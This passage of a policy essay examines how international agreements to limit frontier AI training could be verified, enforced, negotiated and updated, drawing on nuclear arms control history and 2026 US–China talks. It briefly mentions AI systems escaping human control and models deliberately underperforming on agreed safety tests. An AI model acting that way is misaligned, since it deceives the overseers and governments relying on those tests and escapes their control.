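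Inspectors returned to many of the undamaged sites in autumn 2025, the IAEA (2025) told its Board on 19 November. The next day the Board passed another resolution against Iran, and Iran immediately cancelled the agreement on the inspectors' return. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Since then the inspectors have entered only the Bushehr nuclear power station, in June and September. The IAEA believed that an interim deal between Washington and Tehran required wider access, but Iran insisted on keeping key sites closed until there was a final deal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*.

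On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with Russia, China and Niger against. The Council met on 27 October, but Russia and China could block sanctions, so Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic.

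In November Iran told the IAEA that it would not even discuss resuming inspections while the American president was threatening to attack its nuclear sites (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). It said it was still firmly committed to letting them resume once conditions allowed. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, Reuters, 2026).

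The most serious loss concerns Iran's uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the first attacks began. With further enrichment, that could be enough for about ten bombs. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it, or 98 per cent. They are supposed to check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not seen it for seventeen months and did not know where it was. The agency also does not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which its inspectors were due to visit the day the bombing started.

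The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. They also ended the checks that other governments had relied on to know where the uranium was. Attacks on a country's data centres could have a similar effect, except that a model's parameters, unlike uranium, can be copied by a fleeing engineer.

### What remains after a member leaves

Arms control treaties usually let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It has to state its reasons, but no court decides whether they are good enough.

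| Agreement | Notice required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty** | 2 years | Japan gave notice in 1934, and the treaty ended for all five parties in 1936. |
| **NPT** | 3 months | North Korea left in 2003. The treaty is still in force. |
| **ABM Treaty** | 6 months | The United States gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002. |
| **INF Treaty** | 6 months | The United States gave notice in February 2019, and the treaty ended that August. |
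| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | 90 days | No member has left. |
| **New START** | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023 without withdrawing, and the treaty expired in 2026. |

A bilateral agreement ends when either party leaves. A multilateral treaty normally continues for everyone else, although the Washington Naval Treaty ended for all five powers after Japan left, as its terms required. When a treaty continues, its agencies, inspectors and export controls do too, so the remaining members do not have to negotiate them again. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that the NPT's members did not rush to build nuclear weapons after North Korea withdrew, and that Syria's chemical attacks did not lead other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to start using chemical weapons.

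But North Korea was a small, poor country, and its neighbours South Korea and Japan had American protection. An AI treaty might survive the departure of a country that size. If the United States left, a hundred other states might remain, but China would have little reason to keep its laboratories closed. The multilateral form protects an agreement much better against the loss of a minor member than against the loss of a country it was written to restrain.

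Iran may be the next state to leave the NPT. The Russian news agency RIA Novosti reported on 23 November 2026 that Azizi, the chairman of a parliamentary committee, said several withdrawal bills were ready and awaiting a decision by Iran's leaders. Three months after giving notice of withdrawal, Iran would no longer break the treaty by keeping sites closed to inspectors, though its past breaches would still count.

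### Four months' notice for AI

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looks at how states might leave a limit on training compute. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have joined but a few states with weaker AI industries have not. In his example, one of these outside states buys enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The members need to be free to train again before the outside state catches up, so their notice period for leaving should be no longer than that state needs to build the data centre.

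Developers plan to take at least 12 months to build the next very large data centres, but one facility took only about four. Finke therefore recommends four months' notice for withdrawal. That is fairly short by international standards. About 28 per cent of the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010 had a shorter notice period.

The figure depends on where the agreement sets its limit. Finke assumes a run that would occupy a very large data centre. At the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, the outsider would need only about 1,000 H100s, which draw 1.4 megawatts and could probably go into an existing building. By the same reasoning, the notice period would then be weeks.

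It also accounts only for what the departing member needs. The other members would want a longer notice period, with inspectors still present and the chips still under control, so that they could negotiate or prepare. But a long notice period helps them only if the departing state respects it, and a government that means to break out can expel the inspectors the same day it gives notice.

Finke would also reduce the temptation to leave by setting out from the start how the limit could lawfully end. None of the treaties he surveyed specifies the conditions that would make it unnecessary. He suggests a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when developers can safely train larger models. If states expect the limit to rise once the danger is under control, they have less reason to leave. He thinks omitting an exit clause would not keep states in the treaty for long.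 He expects them to comply mainly to protect their reputations, and thinks an agreement that left them too little freedom would make violations more likely.

### If the victim starts training too

Retaliation in kind suits nuclear weapons better than AI. If the Soviet Union had built extra missiles, the United States could have restored the balance by building more of its own, at great expense but without making its missiles any more likely to go off by themselves. If a government limits AI because it fears losing control of it, however, responding to a rival that starts training a dangerous system by training another would add a second risk of disaster.

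Suppose that each project has a 20 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe for everyone. If it doesn't, its owner comes to dominate the other country. If both countries run projects and neither ends in catastrophe, each has an even chance of coming out on top. Count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and being dominated as a loss of D. The victim's expected losses are then:

hold back: 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × D = 20 + 0.80 D

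retaliate: 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × ½ D = 36 + 0.32 D

Retaliation is better for the victim if it considers domination more than about a third as bad as catastrophe (D above about 33). If haste raised each project's risk to 30 per cent once both were racing, the threshold for D would rise to about 56.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a problem with the threat to retaliate. A government that fears its rival more than it fears AI will carry out the threat, but it has less reason to want the limit. A government that mainly fears AI wants the limit badly but may not retaliate, and a rival that knows this can cheat more safely. The threat could still work if neither government could tell which danger the other feared more.

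Egel and Vaynman object more generally that retaliation in kind usually destroys the agreement, forcing the parties to negotiate a new one under worse conditions. They would write milder punishments into the treaty, so that a violator could lose benefits and regain them by returning to compliance. An AI agreement could, for example, cut the violator's allowance of new chips or require inspectors to stay permanently at its data centres. Such punishments suit violations like late declarations or clusters with more chips than allowed, but a state close to completing a dangerous system would probably ignore them.

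### The veto

A Security Council resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member (the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France). The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it orders sanctions or force. The United States and China, the two countries that an AI limit most needs to restrain, could therefore each veto sanctions or force against themselves.

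Permanent members of the Security Council can also use their vetoes to protect their friends. China and Russia supported successive rounds of sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017, but in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored them. Both were willing to act against Iran in 2006, but in September 2026 they joined Iran in condemning its referral to the Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). The Council is most useful when the great powers agree and the violator is weak. Both conditions could well hold for a third country that refused to join an AI limit.

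Snapback could in principle work even against a permanent member. The treaty would have to authorise penalties automatically after a complaint unless a vote stopped them, and the United States and China would have to accept this in advance. Each would then worry that the other might trigger penalties with a false complaint. Negotiators might reduce that danger by requiring a finding from the agency's inspectors first. But a treaty can only authorise penalties, and other countries would still have to apply them to one of the world's two largest economies.

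No country can veto a vote of the IAEA Board, and governments could cite an AI agency's finding when they imposed their own sanctions. A similar finding by an outside agency could have helped the United States in the 9M729 dispute, when it could disclose little about how it knew what the missile had done.

### Sanctions, sabotage and bombs

Countries that want to punish a violator without the Council can start with trade sanctions. Sanctions helped bring Iran to the 2015 deal, but they took years, and Iran kept enriching uranium in the meantime. Sanctions on a great power would also hurt the countries imposing them. In 2025 China answered American tariffs by restricting exports of rare earths, metals that many factories need, and the two governments soon agreed to a truce.

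Refusing to sell chips to a violator would hurt its AI programme more directly than general sanctions, as long as it still needed more chips. This penalty would be harder to use against the United States than against China, because Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have to cut off their most important protector.

Sabotage is faster, and the saboteur can deny it. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly created by the United States and Israel, probably destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium-enrichment centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. It changed their speed while showing the operators normal readings. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to deter one another's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them, first with cyberattacks and ultimately with strikes on data centres. Stuxnet only delayed Iran, however, and a developer can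 save copies of a model during training and restart from the last good one.

Koch and colleagues think that threats of military action may be the most effective way to make a stubborn state comply. They base this on three of their four cases, including the 2003 invasion of Iraq, whose toll they call "enormous". A large data centre is a much easier target than a uranium plant under a mountain. But the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and bombing each other's data centres could start a nuclear war. Force is therefore a realistic threat mainly against countries without nuclear weapons. If great powers bombed sites that inspectors had been visiting, as they did in Iran, other governments would hesitate to let inspectors into theirs.

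### Making a breakout slower

Since every response takes time, negotiators can try to ensure that a breakout takes longer. The 2015 deal with Iran was designed to do this. Iran cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,000 and gave up nearly all its enriched uranium. American officials estimated that Iran would then need about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Other governments would have had that year to restore sanctions, negotiate or prepare an attack.

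For AI the equivalent sum is:

breakout time = time to free the chips from the treaty's controls + compute needed ÷ compute available

If a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train, then on the same assumptions as before, a country that seized 1 million H100s from monitored data centres could train it in 23 days. With 100,000 it would need almost eight months, and with 10,000 more than six years. Limiting how many chips each country keeps would therefore give the others much more time to respond than any notice period would.

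The gain would shrink if research continued. If better methods cut the required compute by two-thirds every year, the eight months would fall to less than three after one year and to under four weeks after two. To preserve the gain, the parties would have to remove chips at the same pace or stop the research.

Negotiators could also make the chips take longer to free. They could divide clusters into small groups joined by slow connections, which a government would have to rebuild before a large run, and keep some of each country's chips in data centres abroad, so that it could not seize them all at once. Finke mentions proposals for members to hold digital keys to one another's AI hardware, so that any of them could stop a rival's chips by withholding its key. The victim could then respond quickly, without bloodshed and without restarting the race.

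No such system exists, and Finke assumes that his agreement would have to work without one. The system would also give each government a switch that could turn off permitted AI in its rival's hospitals and banks. Requiring two or three of five keys might be safer than requiring only one, because a hostile government could not then shut down its rival's AI by itself. But the United States and China would each have to trust the other key holders to act when it had caught its rival cheating.

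## Could either structure be agreed in time and kept up to date?

The United States and Russia negotiated New START in eleven months. The Chemical Weapons Convention took nearly thirteen years to negotiate and four more to enter into force. An AI limit that took as long as the Convention could easily come too late. Even a limit agreed quickly would need regular revision, because better training methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability.

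| Agreement | Formal talks began | From talks to signature | From signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SALT I** | November 1969 | 2 years 6 months | 4 months |
| **INF Treaty** | November 1981 | 6 years | 6 months |
| **START I** | June 1982 | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 4 months |
| **New START** | May 2009 | 11 months | 10 months |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | August 1965 | 2 years 11 months | 1 year 8 months |
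| **Chemical Weapons Convention** | March 1980 | 12 years 10 months | 4 years 3 months |
| **Nuclear test ban** | January 1994 | 2 years 8 months | Not in force after 30 years |

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. Ireland first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, seven years before the United States presented a draft treaty. Diplomats discussed chemical weapons for over a decade before setting up a working group in 1980.

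Bilateral treaties were not always faster to negotiate than multilateral ones. START I took three times as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The multilateral treaties took longer to enter into force after signature, because so many governments had to ratify them first. The NPT needed ratification by its three founders and 40 other states, and the Chemical Weapons Convention needed 65 ratifications. START I was unusual among the bilateral treaties in also being delayed at this stage, because the Soviet Union broke up before either side had ratified it.

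Negotiators in long talks spent much of the time waiting for politics to change. Soviet delegates walked out of the INF talks in November 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Europe, and negotiations resumed only in March 1985. In February 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to negotiate over intermediate-range missiles separately from the dispute over American missile defences, and the negotiators finished within ten months.

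The faster agreements also drew on earlier work. New START's negotiators could adapt START I's definitions and inspection rules, and were in a hurry because START I was about to expire. SALT I needed no inspectors because the satellites were already in orbit. The NPT assigned verification to the IAEA, which had opened eight years before the treaty's first draft. The test ban's negotiators could rely on seismologists who had been working since 1976 on ways to share data.

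Governments can also agree a new multilateral treaty quickly. They negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, between December 1986 and September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. It helped that they had already agreed a general convention on the ozone layer, that a few companies made most of the chemicals, and that the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. A few companies also make the best AI chips, but they have no substitute to sell if governments stop large training runs.

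Negotiators of an AI limit have no earlier limit to extend, but they can start from drafts like the one by Scher and colleagues. They could also save time by using existing inspection methods and adding better ones later.

### Why the test ban is still waiting

The nuclear test-ban treaty lists 44 countries that must all ratify it before it takes effect. They are the countries that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power plants or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia insisted that the list include India, Israel and Pakistan because they did not want to give up testing while those three remained free to test.

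The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs to enter into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified it, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. Russia ratified it in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was matching the American position. The US Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against, when approval required a two-thirds majority. Opponents doubted that anyone could detect small secret tests and worried that American weapons might become unreliable without testing.

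India's objections to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty show how a rule designed to bring a country into a treaty can harden its opposition. India wanted a deadline for nuclear disarmament and resented a clause that pressured it to join. In August 1996 it blocked the text at the Geneva conference, which worked by consensus. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. That majority was enough to open the treaty for signature but not to bring it into force.

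The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has had some effect even though it has not entered into force. Over its first 25 years only India, Pakistan and North Korea openly tested nuclear weapons, and the monitoring network was running for most of that time. An AI treaty that was not in force would probably achieve less, because its inspectors would have no right to enter a data centre.

An AI treaty could take effect once countries with a set share of the world's compute had joined, instead of waiting for a list of named countries. The Paris climate agreement took effect once 55 countries with 55 per cent of emissions had joined, less than a year after governments adopted it. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has 72 per cent of AI compute and China about 10, so a threshold of 95 per cent would require both to join. That would give the two countries that matter most a veto, which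 is probably unavoidable, but no country with less than 5 per cent could block the treaty alone.

### The agency that Moscow refused

In 1946 the United States proposed a far more powerful nuclear agency than the IAEA. The idea came from a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. Its scientific adviser was Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the first atomic bombs.

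The committee thought that inspections alone would fail. If governments ran their own uranium and plutonium plants, inspectors would constantly have to judge whether the work was peaceful. The committee wanted an international authority to own uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants itself. Any such plant run by a government would then be a violation, whatever its purpose, and inspectors would only have to find it. A ban on all large training runs would simplify inspectors' work in the same way.

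Bernard Baruch, a financier President Truman chose to present the plan, added punishments for violators. He told the UN on 14 June 1946 that there "must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the new control system was working.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy them within three months, and would work out the details of control afterwards. Soviet leaders had several reasons to refuse Baruch's version:

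- Most UN members were friendly to the United States at the time, so the veto was the Soviet Union's main protection against being outvoted.
- The authority's staff would have surveyed Soviet territory for uranium, and would have learned a great deal about a secretive country.
- The United States would have kept its bombs until the last stage, and its scientists would still have known how to make them afterwards.
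- Stalin already had a bomb project and had no intention of giving it up.

On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and it and the United States did not agree to limit their arsenals until 1972.

It is hard to say whether a gentler plan would have worked, given Stalin's determination to have the bomb. But the dispute over who moves first would arise again over AI. China would probably reject an agreement that opened its data centres to inspection while American companies went on training larger models. A shared training threshold avoids part of this problem because both countries could stop on the same day. It would still preserve whatever lead the United States had by then, and American researchers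 would keep what they had learned.

### Changing the rules afterwards

Two parties can settle many details without a new treaty. New START allowed its consultative commission to change the treaty's protocol if the change did not affect substantive rights or obligations. But changing the main limits would have required a formal amendment and the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate.

Even a commission of two countries can take years to settle an important question. In 1993 American and Russian delegates began discussing how to distinguish defences against short-range missiles, which the ABM Treaty allowed, from defences against long-range ones, which it restricted. They agreed on a test, based partly on the speed of the target missile, only in 1997. President Clinton never submitted the agreements to the Senate, so they never took effect. Negotiators might have similar trouble deciding whether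 a new way of building AI counts as training.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a special procedure for updating its lists of chemicals:

1. A member proposes a change, and the OPCW's director-general has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation.
3. If the Council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
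4. If anyone objects, all the members decide at their next conference.
5. The change normally takes effect 180 days after the director-general announces its approval.

An unopposed change could therefore take about 420 days. The first additions to the lists took longer, about 20 months from the first proposal. In October 2018 the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding the family of nerve agents used against Sergei Skripal seven months earlier. The Council recommended the addition in January 2019, but Russia, which had proposed a list of its own, objected. In November 2019 the members adopted the original proposal and an amended Russian one by consensus, and the additions took effect on 7 June 2020.

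That is quick for a treaty with 193 members, but this was only a technical change to a list. An amendment to the Convention's main articles fails if a single member votes against it at the amendment conference. The NPT's members have never amended it.

The Montreal Protocol is a better model for a number that has to change often. Its members can tighten existing limits by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The new limits bind every member after six months, including those that voted against them. In 1990 members used this procedure to turn a planned 50 per cent cut in the main chemicals into a complete phase-out by 2000. The United States and China might accept such a rule for an AI threshold if the majority had to include both of them, but each could then block a lower limit.

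### A cap that has to fall

Suppose that governments agree to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year. To keep the same abilities out of reach after three years, they would have to lower the cap to:

10²⁴ ÷ 3³ = 10²⁴ ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10²² FLOP

SALT I took just under three years from the first talks to entry into force. If an AI treaty took as long, its compute cap would need to be about 27 times lower on its first day than the one negotiators had in mind when talks began. If a revision took 20 months, as the chemical weapons treaty's did, developers could by the end use the permitted compute to do what had required about six times as much when the revision began.

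The threefold rate is uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Halving every eight months is a factor of 2.8 a year. The required cap depends heavily on which figure is right.

| Compute needed for a given ability | Fall per year | Cap needed after three years |
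|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Halves every 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10²² FLOP |
| Falls to a third every year | 3 times | 3.7 × 10²² FLOP |
| Halves every 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Falls to a tenth every year | 10 times | 10²¹ FLOP |

Ho and colleagues measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. Developers have since found other ways to improve models, such as training them to reason through problems at length, so the older rate may well be too low for today's most useful abilities. The last row illustrates what a much faster rate would mean.

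The limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall as well. For a banned run to go on taking an evader about four years, governments would have to reduce the permitted cluster to:

16 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.6 of a chip

Lowering the compute cap and the permitted cluster size works only for a few years unless research slows down too, because the parties would eventually have to control single processors, which is a very different task from monitoring data centres. If restrictions on research cut the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the cap would need to fall only to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP after three years, and the permitted cluster to about five chips.

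Negotiators could also schedule the reductions in advance. The cap would fall every year unless members voted to keep it unchanged, so a government that wanted to delay a reduction would have to win the vote. But a schedule based on the wrong rate would become less accurate each year. If the treaty assumed a threefold annual fall and the true figure were fivefold, the cap would be more than four times too high after three years. Someone would still have to measure progress and correct the schedule. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes an emergency power to change the rules in urgent cases.

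### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

American and Chinese leaders met three times in 2026 and talked about AI each time. They have agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of incidents, but they have not agreed to any limits on AI development.

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. China's foreign ministry then announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. The Next Web reported that the summit produced no schedule, working group or signed text.

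Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in September, and the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November. They also agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the subject "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while the Chinese statement called it AI (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose.

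The two presidents also wanted different things. Xi said that AI must always remain under human control, while Trump wanted to leave it "exactly where it is", according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share their methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

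The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured at least "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He also said that day that he would not let strong regulation hold the technology back. Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how this would work.

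The military understanding goes further than the one from 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2026 version covers all major military operations, but a human could be "involved" by approving a list of targets in a few seconds, and each government can decide for itself what counts as major. Because the understanding concerns how armed forces use AI, both countries could also keep to it while training models of any size.

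Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They seem to have left their planned tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce for that meeting, according to AsiaOne.

### A hotline is not a limit

Several commentators have compared the AI incident channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct link and had it working by the end of August. The link used teleprinters, and the agreement specified the cable route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki. Leaders first used it in earnest during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967.

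The hotline did not restrict any weapon. The first limit came in a separate treaty that August, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They agreed on the text in ten days, after five years of failed talks on a wider ban. SALT I came nine years after the hotline.

An AI channel would also depend on more people. In 1963 the governments controlled the weapons they wanted to talk about, but an AI incident might begin inside a private company, which would have to notice it, understand it and tell its government before anyone could warn the other country. The channel will probably be little use unless both governments require their companies to report incidents quickly.

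It could still help a later agreement. Officials would get used to exchanging technical information, and a government accused of a violation would have a quick way to explain itself. But the first talks on AI between the American and Chinese governments, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of president in Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) blames this mainly on staffing, because generalist diplomats and White House officials ran the talks rather than institutions with both technical knowledge and authority over AI.

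### Whether to negotiate at all

The R Street Institute wants the United States to use the talks to identify shared concerns, set up crisis channels and move towards a common view of military AI, but to sign nothing. By November the two governments had at least begun all three. R Street worries that such talks will gradually lead to binding limits, especially with the Treasury in charge, because finance officials may want results that look good at a summit.

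That drift has not happened so far. The weakness in R Street's argument is that it covers only what the United States might lose by honouring an agreement that others break. If the danger is an AI system that nobody can control, both countries could also lose by racing. Readers who think that danger is remote will find R Street's argument much stronger than those who don't.

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in the Biden White House, would combine narrow talks with more pressure. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May summit, he argued that China would not negotiate seriously while it thought it could catch up. He put the American lead at eight months and thought stricter chip controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months, which would make China fear American AI enough to want limits on both sides.

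McGuire traces China's reluctance partly to a general distrust of arms control. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, and they believe that concessions in arms talks contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis, which in McGuire's view gave American and Soviet leaders a personal sense of responsibility for avoiding catastrophe. At the Geneva talks, he recalls, the United States sent technical experts and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

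McGuire's account of Chinese motives is plausible, but the history of nuclear arms control does not favour his remedy. The United States had a monopoly on the bomb in 1946, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own. The two sides limited their arsenals only once the arsenals were roughly equal. McGuire could reply that China depends on American chips, whereas the Soviet Union never depended on American uranium. Even so, his strategy requires the United States to develop AI as fast as it can in the meantime. If the purpose of a limit is to reduce the danger from AI itself, this would increase that danger.

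China may also already want some rules. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum at Stanford University, thinks Beijing fears that American companies will develop powerful hacking tools and deny China access to them. This would leave Chinese telephone networks and infrastructure exposed, so China has a reason to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication. That fear doesn't give China a reason to stop training large models, and the same contributor expects it to also speed up its own development.

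McGuire also thought nuclear weapons were probably the only area where both governments would willingly give up a military advantage from AI. The Shenzhen understanding is so loose that neither side has clearly given up anything, so it is not a clear counterexample.

American policy has been fairly close to McGuire's. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. But Washington still lets China buy the H200, a second-tier NVIDIA chip, under licence, whereas McGuire wanted to close every such loophole.

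In a Brookings article, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) ask for much less. They want US and Chinese government experts to exchange methods for testing models and reducing a few shared risks, such as cyberattacks, the use of AI to help make weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Each country would adopt whatever it found useful, without waiting for the other to do the same. The talks would leave out chip controls and access to American models, and the US would not press China to restrict its downloadable models. Their goal is not a binding treaty or even shared norms.

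MacCarthy and Schonander see the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons as a good model. Each government had already decided that humans should control such weapons, so the two governments only had to negotiate when and how to say so. This approach works when a country would choose restraint on its own. A training limit is harder, because each government may be willing to stop only if the other does. Parallel promises don't assure either government that the other will stop, and the exchange they propose includes no way to check that the promises are kept.

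Technical talks might at least produce the people a negotiation would need. It is not obvious whom the United States or China would send today to negotiate a training threshold. Asia Society finds that in both countries, the officials who know how to test advanced models are not the ones with much authority. The American testing centre, CAISI, has voluntary agreements with the leading companies but cannot stop a release. In China, many ministries share responsibility for AI, but none has a clear mandate to evaluate the most advanced models.

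Asia Society expects a mixture of technical channels, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures to emerge over at least one or two years, rather than a single arms control treaty. Scholars at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai are hopeful about cooperation in the long run. Another Fudan commentary identifies an advantage in letting trade negotiators coordinate AI talks, because they meet often and know each other. R Street considers the same arrangement a danger. The arrangement also makes it more likely that AI safety will be traded for concessions on chips or tariffs.

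A different proposal is to sign a treaty now that takes effect later. An essay in the South China Morning Post, apparently from 2025, proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" between the United States and China. Development would continue until models came too close to being able to cause a global disaster, for example by escaping human control. A network of national AI safety institutes that includes China would decide when a model had reached that point. Governments would use their control over computing power to make developers cooperate.

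This appeals to governments that disagree about how soon the danger will arrive. A sceptical government gives up little by signing, because it thinks the limit may never apply. Negotiators could also settle questions that take a long time to negotiate, including who ratifies and who inspects, before an emergency.

The difficulty is agreeing that the moment has come. The country whose model sets off the warning would probably be in the lead, and so have the most to gain from disputing the result. Soviet officials disputed the purpose of the Krasnoyarsk radar for years, although it was visible from space. A warning sign would therefore have to be something both sides could measure in the same way, such as a model's score on a test agreed beforehand. Developers would also have to be unable to make a model underperform on the test deliberately.

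Inspectors and their equipment would also need to be ready before the warning came. Scher and Thiergart estimated that it would take two to three years to develop and install secure processors that could show what AI chips compute. If governments waited for the warning before starting that work, they could not check compliance with the limit for the first few years. Signing early saves time only if governments also begin inspections and install the equipment early, which would cost money and expose secrets.

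## How could the two structures be combined?

Governments used both structures to control nuclear weapons. Bilateral treaties limited the American and Soviet arsenals, while the NPT and the IAEA covered nearly all other countries. Countries that export nuclear technology added a third arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members and sets conditions for selling reactors, fuel and equipment. Governments built this system piece by piece between 1957 and the mid-1970s, without an overall plan.

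| Layer | What it did | What it needed from the others |
|---|---|---|
| **US–Soviet treaties** | Capped or banned certain weapons of the two superpowers | Confidence that no third country would build a comparable arsenal |
| **NPT and IAEA** | Kept most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons and checked their nuclear material | Some sign that the superpowers were restraining themselves, and exporters who refused to supply countries that rejected inspections |
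| **Nuclear Suppliers Group** | Coordinated controls on nuclear exports | Inspectors who could confirm what buyers did with their purchases |

Exporters and inspectors relied on each other most directly. The NPT forbids its members to sell nuclear material or specialised equipment to a country without nuclear weapons unless the IAEA can inspect the material involved. In 1992 the suppliers' group went further and generally required buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear material. Exporters therefore did not have to rely on trusting their customers, and countries had much more to lose by refusing inspections.

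The breakup of the Soviet Union linked the other two layers. Russia's parliament approved START I in November 1992, but only on condition that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine first join the NPT as countries without nuclear weapons. Ukraine joined last, on 5 December 1994, and START I took effect the same day.

The layers can also fail separately. New START expired in February 2026, but IAEA inspections and export controls continued. Countries that gave up nuclear weapons now have less reason to believe that the nuclear powers will keep their promise to disarm.

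An AI limit could copy the nuclear pattern, with the United States and China checking each other, an agency checking everyone else, and the chipmaking countries controlling exports. But the nuclear superpowers kept their weapons, and the IAEA never had to count them. A training cap would bind the United States and China too, so other members would want evidence that both were complying, which inspections between the two would not provide.

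### What Brazil and Argentina built

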